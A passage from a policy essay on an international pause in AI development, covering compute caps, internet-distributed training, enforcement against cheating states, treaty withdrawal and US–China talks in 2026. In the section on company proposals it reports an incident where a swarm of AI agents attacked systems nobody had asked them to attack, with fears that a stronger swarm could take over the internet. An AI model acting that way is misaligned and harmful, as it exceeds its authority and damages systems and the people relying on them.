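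The commenter would rather destroy chips, factories and EUV machines, which inspectors can see and count. A participant who worked on the scenario suggests heavily restricting the supply of compute while allowing research to continue, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The evidence that major advances need large experiments supports this approach, because a chip shortage would slow research as well as training. A shortage would do less to stop someone from improving a model with better data.

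Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, has conceded that publication alone will not discourage enough research and that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. The two camps therefore agree that governments would have to interfere with research to some extent, but disagree about whether to do it in public.

### Training over the internet

Distributed training could let developers avoid large data centres. Several groups already train models on computers that communicate over the ordinary internet. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP for each of the model's weights and each token of text, which gives these approximate totals:

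| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 20 groups of at least 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

The training run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) was the largest of its kind at the time, by both computing and model size. It used about half the computing MIRI would allow in any training run. But its participants needed expensive equipment. *Orion-100B*, an announcement by the rival developer Macrocosmos, puts the cost at about $50 an hour for each group of eight chips.

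Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, and TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced. But it used only 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip about a third as fast as the H100. Together they roughly match 15 H100s and so would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

Pluralis-8B is the most relevant to home computers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, divided the model into seven stages and gave each volunteer's machine one stage. Coordinating programs sent each batch of text through one machine at each stage, avoiding any that had failed. Compression cut the data passing between stages by a factor of about 100. Machines working on the same stage occasionally averaged a small part of their weights in the background, so no machine had to wait. Over 40 days, volunteers'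 machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the system achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a comparable run on H100s in a data centre.

No volunteer had the full set of weights, so police who seized one machine would not get the model. But Pluralis ran the program that admitted new machines and the services that saved the model's progress, so governments could shut down a public project like this by acting against its organisers. A cheating state could run those services itself and use its own machines, but it would then have to hide the machines or explain their use.

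Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest data-centre runs. The computing used in internet runs had been growing by a factor of 20 a year, compared with 5 for data-centre runs, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. The volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins, once reached a speed that would allow about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is 20 times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and a fiftieth of a 10²⁷ limit.

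Splitting a training run across more sites also wastes computing. Going from one site to eight has roughly the same effect as cutting the compute by a third, and Epoch AI extrapolates that a run over 10,000 sites might need six times as much computing as a normal one. A government trying to evade an agreement might accept that penalty, though it is large for a company paying its own electricity bill.

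### Home computers

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's current phones and computers. A government could hardly use that many in secret. If rapid economic growth put production of consumer devices on course to reach about twice its present level, the plan would cap production with tradable permits, redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or do both. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

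Critics called Plan A's chip controls Orwellian and a "global panopticon". Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that the government would regulate factories, not search people's homes. Nobody would lose a laptop or need a licence to buy one, though buyers might pay a tax until manufacturers had redesigned the chips. He compares the rules for data-centre chips to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. By his estimate, the chip industry would go from about averagely regulated to among the most heavily regulated 5 per cent of American industries. He adds that banks already monitor ordinary purchases far more closely than Plan A would monitor computers.

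Alexander's reply is convincing about the plan as written, but it relies on the 5 to 10 per cent estimate, which will fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, training the same model would take only 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of today's devices after three years. A cap on production would not remove the billions of devices that people already own, and governments could then have to choose between accepting the risk and inspecting private computers. Alexander concedes a similar point about university equipment. He thinks that once a few scattered supercomputers are enough to train a dangerous AI, rivals can no longer make an agreement that works without trust.

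### Countries outside the agreement

MIRI argues that a pause can work even if some countries refuse to join. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly every stage of chip production, and would deny outsiders new chips and the machines to make them. The coalition would also monitor its own data centres so that outsiders could not rent chips there for forbidden work. The outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out.

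The coalition would also bar citizens and companies of member states from funding, teaching, hosting or publishing banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to do safer work, partly to make them harder for other countries to hire. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's data centres and help with monitoring costs. Those that stayed out would face trade restrictions, including bans on selling their AI services to members.

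MIRI acknowledges that a pause would have serious weaknesses. A single reckless project could make everyone else's restraint pointless. Companies outside the coalition would have lower costs, so companies inside it would press their governments to leave. Research by outsiders could make small clusters more dangerous and might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, though MIRI expects this to take many years.

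Existing chips are the most immediate difficulty. A country outside the agreement with 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit in three days, long before the chips wore out. MIRI therefore says that countries with very large stocks must join, and it proposes sanctions and visa bans if incentives fail. This would make the coalition's task easier, but the argument for partial membership would then apply only to countries with few chips.

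MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with states that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has so far survived that failure, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single comparable failure to enforce an AI pause would be fatal to humanity.

### Responding to a suspected breach

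Under MIRI's agreement, a credible suspicion would lead to a challenge inspection within 24 hours. If any country, member or not, were moving towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with sanctions. It could then use cyberattacks to interrupt the work and, after that, seize or disable the hardware. In extreme cases it could destroy the project.

Sanctions can take months to have any effect, much longer than a forbidden training run. MIRI's low limit helps because exceeding it would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. If danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach it, so governments that detected the breach early would have time to investigate. Better algorithms would shrink this margin over time. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would become dangerous after 6.3 years if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or after three years if it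 grew tenfold each year.

Governments would need that time to rule out false alarms. If 1,000 data centres were each tested once a month, and the test wrongly indicated cheating one time in a thousand, there would be 12 false alarms a year. If a real violation occurred once in 20 years, there would be 240 false alarms for every violation. Inspectors could resolve most of them by visiting the site, as long as the inspected government let them in and the accuser had not already announced sanctions.

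False alarms are most dangerous when the response is an attack. Under Plan A's "mutually assured compute destruction", a government that feared an attack during a crisis might strike first or move its chips somewhere safer, and its rival could mistake the relocation for preparation to cheat. The threat of attack is also least useful against hidden chips, because a government can't bomb a site it hasn't found. Remote off switches on the chips would give governments a less violent option, if both sides trusted the hardware.

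### When a party leaves

Alexander uses two nuclear agreements to show how a pause could collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian long-range weapons for decades. Russia suspended the last of them, New START, in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits even though inspections had stopped. The treaty expired in 2026. Russia's promise had some value because missile forces grow slowly. A similar promise about AI would have much less value, because a government with 2 million H100-equivalents, about China's stock at the end of 2025, could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in two weeks.

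The Iran nuclear deal, which limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief, had been in force for barely two years when the United States left in 2018. Iran had stored most of its centrifuges rather than destroying them, and it began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. An AI agreement that only switched chips off would similarly leave each party with chips it could switch back on. Either side could start the agreement's collapse, including one that nobody suspected of cheating.

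MIRI's proposal would make withdrawal slow. A departing state would have 12 months to help neutralise its large clusters and other equipment that could lead to superintelligence, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards. This works only if the state cooperates during that time. If it expelled the inspectors on the first day, the other members would have to disable its chips within days or accept that it might use them.

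Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, criticises Plan A for accumulating "dry tinder", meaning data centres that companies could quickly turn to unrestricted AI research if the agreement broke down. If the world's computing power doubled each year, it would grow about a thousandfold over a ten-year agreement. Dismantling the supply chain would avoid this build-up, and the commenter who proposed it thinks countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild it and train leading models again.

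One of Plan A's authors worries that a world with few chips would be more vulnerable to cheating. A hidden project with 100,000 GPUs might gain a large advantage over countries that had given up powerful AI, though it would gain little over rivals that still had it. The commenter replies that such a project would still have to build robots, weapons and more chips before it could dominate anyone, and that other governments would notice. Building more legal chips therefore offers some protection against a hidden project, but it would also make the race faster and more dangerous if the agreement ended.

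## Whether governments would agree

At the end of 2026 the United States and China were holding talks on the risks of AI, but neither had committed to slowing its development. The heads of the leading American AI companies had called for a slower pace, though the most prominent of them opposed a pause.

### What the companies proposed

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive changed the public debate with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable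 swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and none of the steps specifies a number of FLOP or chips.

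OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk, who sells Anthropic data-centre capacity, wrote "Dario is right". Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

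By November Amodei had proposed laws that would require audits and set "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. But he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). MIRI therefore can't cite the September statements as support for the halt it proposes. They are closer to the early part of Plan A, but without the joint control of chips.

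### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI, so the accord's title does not refer to the superintelligence that MIRI wants to prevent. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

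None of these terms limits compute. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same time, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

On 3 December the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Those auditors could help with a later agreement, since anyone with access to a company's records could also check how it uses its chips. But checking chip use would be a new task for them, and they would answer to an American programme that China has no part in.

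### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the White House and China's State Council, except that the White House calls the dialogue "Super Intelligence" and the State Council calls it "AI".

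Xi wanted AI to stay "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Beijing then called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same split as in September. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami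 in mid-December.

| Step in 2026 | Who agreed to it | What it covers | Limit on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing plan, September | Anthropic, first step only | Outside evaluators inside the company | None |
| White House Accord, September | Six American companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | None |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | The United States and China | Exchanging views and warnings | None |
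| Shenzhen understanding, November | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in major military action | None |

Even the incident channel was unfinished two days before the Shenzhen meeting, when public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

China's public position is more favourable to an agreement than Trump's, but Beijing has had to concede little so far. Xi can call for cooperation without offering to open China's data centres to inspection, because Washington has rejected global rules. An offer to declare chips or let inspectors in would be stronger evidence that China would accept an agreement.

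### What each side would give up

The United States has far more chips than China and would lose much of that advantage if both countries were held to the same limit. China might therefore welcome an enforced limit.

Suppose each government gives 100 points to winning the race, 50 to a tie and 0 to losing, and both think the United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 70 points to Washington and 30 to Beijing, so only Beijing prefers a tie. Now add a probability *c* that the race ends in a catastrophe for everyone, which both governments score at −100. For Washington, the value of racing becomes

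**70 × (1 − c) − 100 × c = 70 − 170c**

This falls below 50 when *c* is above about 12 per cent. If Washington thought a catastrophe would be no worse than losing to China, *c* would have to exceed 29 per cent. The scores are invented, but they show that the American decision depends on how likely and how bad officials think a catastrophe would be, so a president who dismisses the danger has no reason to accept a tie.

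Beijing's preference for a tie also depends on whether it believes the agreement would produce one. It might suspect that Washington wants to keep China in second place, or to learn where China's chips are and then leave the agreement. Amodei's plan would do little to reassure it, since he says pacing could preserve "the United States' lead in AI".

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, Friedman thinks this conflict may leave no deal both sides would accept. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which makes it attractive to Beijing and probably unacceptable to Washington. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI they control to stronger AI under a joint regime. The Communist Party regards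 technological self-reliance as essential to its security.

### Export controls as leverage

One view is that export controls make a deal more likely. China wants chips it cannot buy, so Washington could offer them in return for inspections. Controls also protect the American lead, which might make a slowdown feel less risky. Amodei wants talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and Anthropic's policy chief asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China.

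The US Commerce Department strengthened this leverage with a new rule on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using such data centres to get around the export ban. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such a company would have good reason to want an agreement that restored some access.

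The opposite view is that controls push China to make its own chips and convince it that American promises are worthless. The H200 is the main test so far. Trump decided in December 2025 to allow its sale to China, and a year later it was still the best chip China could buy under licence. Yet Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" while China built up its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If Chinese companies don't want the chips Washington already allows, an offer to sell more of them will do little to win China's agreement.

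This evidence is weaker than it looks because Bessent was defending his own government's policy, and because the H200 is a second-tier chip that Chinese buyers might ignore while still being eager for Blackwells. Bessent also thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and Epoch AI's production estimates are consistent with that. So the leverage will probably last for several years, but it will shrink as Huawei's output grows.

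The new rule didn't stop the leaders from agreeing on guardrails, although *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. The agreement is only modest evidence against the claim that controls destroy trust, because an incident hotline requires much less trust than foreign inspectors do.

US export controls on chips give China a reason to accept inspections only if the United States is prepared to relax them in return. Friedman suggests relaxing the controls conditionally. For example, the United States could sell better chips only to Chinese data centres that inspectors monitor. Congress may make this harder, because the AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell sales would stop a president from quickly offering those chips in a negotiation.

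### Secrets, power and forgone benefits

Inspections could expose military and commercial secrets. To limit this risk, network taps and sealed clusters could report whether a site is complying while keeping the underlying data inside the building. Friedman argues that each side would still have to trust the hardware, the inspectors and the other government's promise not to use inspections for spying. He also notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, core work on physical inspections and on preventing leaks is behind schedule or hasn't started.

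The objection is strongest for military data centres. For civilian ones, companies have begun to accept similar scrutiny. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. This will show whether outsiders can examine a leading lab without leaking its methods, but not whether the lab would admit Chinese officials, who would have a much stronger motive to leak them.

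A joint regime could also give too much power to the people who run it. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China would at first control the council that decides who may buy chipmaking equipment. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests in that supply chain and would bargain over them. He also warns that AI could concentrate more power in the Chinese party-state whatever happens internationally.

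MIRI replies that an unrestrained race could concentrate power even more. This is a good answer while the halt is in force, because neither government would have a superintelligence. It is weaker for the period afterwards, because two governments that had spent years deciding who could use advanced chips might not want to give up that role.

A pause would also delay useful inventions. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People could keep using existing models during a pause, but they would have to wait for discoveries that need better ones.

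The number of lives lost to a pause depends heavily on its length. Suppose more advanced AI would save 20 million lives a year. A one-year pause would then mean 20 million more deaths, or 0.25 per cent of a world population of about 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the pause would be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. A 30-year pause would have to reduce it by more than 7.5 points. Someone who thinks the risk is 2 per cent could therefore support a short pause and reasonably oppose MIRI's. Amodei believes even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

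### Verification and political will

Friedman's main criticism is that being able to check an agreement doesn't give governments a reason to sign it. The United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites linked to the armed forces. Even if they signed, equipment that detects violations wouldn't stop the next president or party leader from leaving an agreement that had become a bad deal.

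Friedman also doubts that either government could do what Plan A asks. He thinks the plan assumes each country has the other's strengths. In the United States, private companies own the labs and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and treaties need the Senate's consent. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work.

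Plan A's designers would accept some of this, and they present the plan as a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to Friedman, individual authors give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and their analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

The risk of collapse is a weaker reason not to sign than that figure suggests. If a collapse merely returned both countries to the race they would have had anyway, they would have lost little by trying. The risk is a strong reason not to sign if one side expects to be further behind when the race resumes, for example because its rival used the inspections to steal algorithms.

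Verification still matters, because without it a deal can fail even when both governments want one. In the scoring example, Beijing prefers a real tie to racing, but it would refuse a tie it expected the United States to break in secret. Good monitoring removes that obstacle, but it doesn't reduce Washington's reluctance to give up its lead.

Friedman himself supports research on verification. He would start with hotlines, human control over nuclear decisions, shared tests for specific dangers and limited access to civilian data centres, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility. Diplomacy in 2026 is much closer to these first steps than to a grand bargain. But if Amodei is right that AI could cause a disaster within a year, one could happen while governments are still negotiating them.

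### Money and public opinion

Investors could lose a great deal from a halt. Anthropic's closing share price on its first day of trading, 19 November, valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to spend more than $3 trillion, mostly on data centres and related costs, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

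During a pause on training, companies could still charge customers for existing models. But investors have paid for growth, and much of that growth depends on better models. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists profit, competition and Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

The direct benefit to the wider economy is smaller so far. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the stock-market boom. A government could probably tolerate losing that much output, but a sudden fall in share prices would worry it more, since voters' pensions and savings are invested in AI companies.

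Most American voters want AI to slow down. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) discusses a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

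These polls show support for caution, but the pollsters did not ask people whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres or lower share prices. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a 32-country survey by Ipsos, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Public pressure for a pause may therefore be strongest in the United States, which has the most to give up.

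### What could speed things up

Talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly arms control can move. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. If talks on an AI pause began now and took as long to produce a text, they would finish in 2041, a year after superintelligence arrives in Plan A's scenario.

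A pause would initially need fewer countries to sign, though, and two frightened governments can move faster. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty two months after that. They had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958, so by the time of the crisis they already knew what they disagreed about.

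The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was a small warning. It helped change Amodei's mind, and an Anthropic researcher's resignation brought the danger to public attention, but the results were a voluntary accord and an unfinished hotline. A larger accident might prompt stronger action, particularly if it harmed both countries and investigators could show that the AI had acted against its developer's wishes. Neither government could then blame the other, and each would have reason to fear its own labs.

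An attack that Americans blamed on China would probably make an agreement less likely. Bessent already argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and a serious attack would strengthen his case for racing. The cause might also be unclear for weeks. A working incident channel would help most during that time, because a government that had lost control of a system could warn the other before the other concluded that it was under attack.

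If Chinese chips caught up, the United States might be more willing to accept parity with China, because it would have less of a lead to give up. But it would also have lost its leverage over chips, and inspectors would have many more Chinese factories to monitor.
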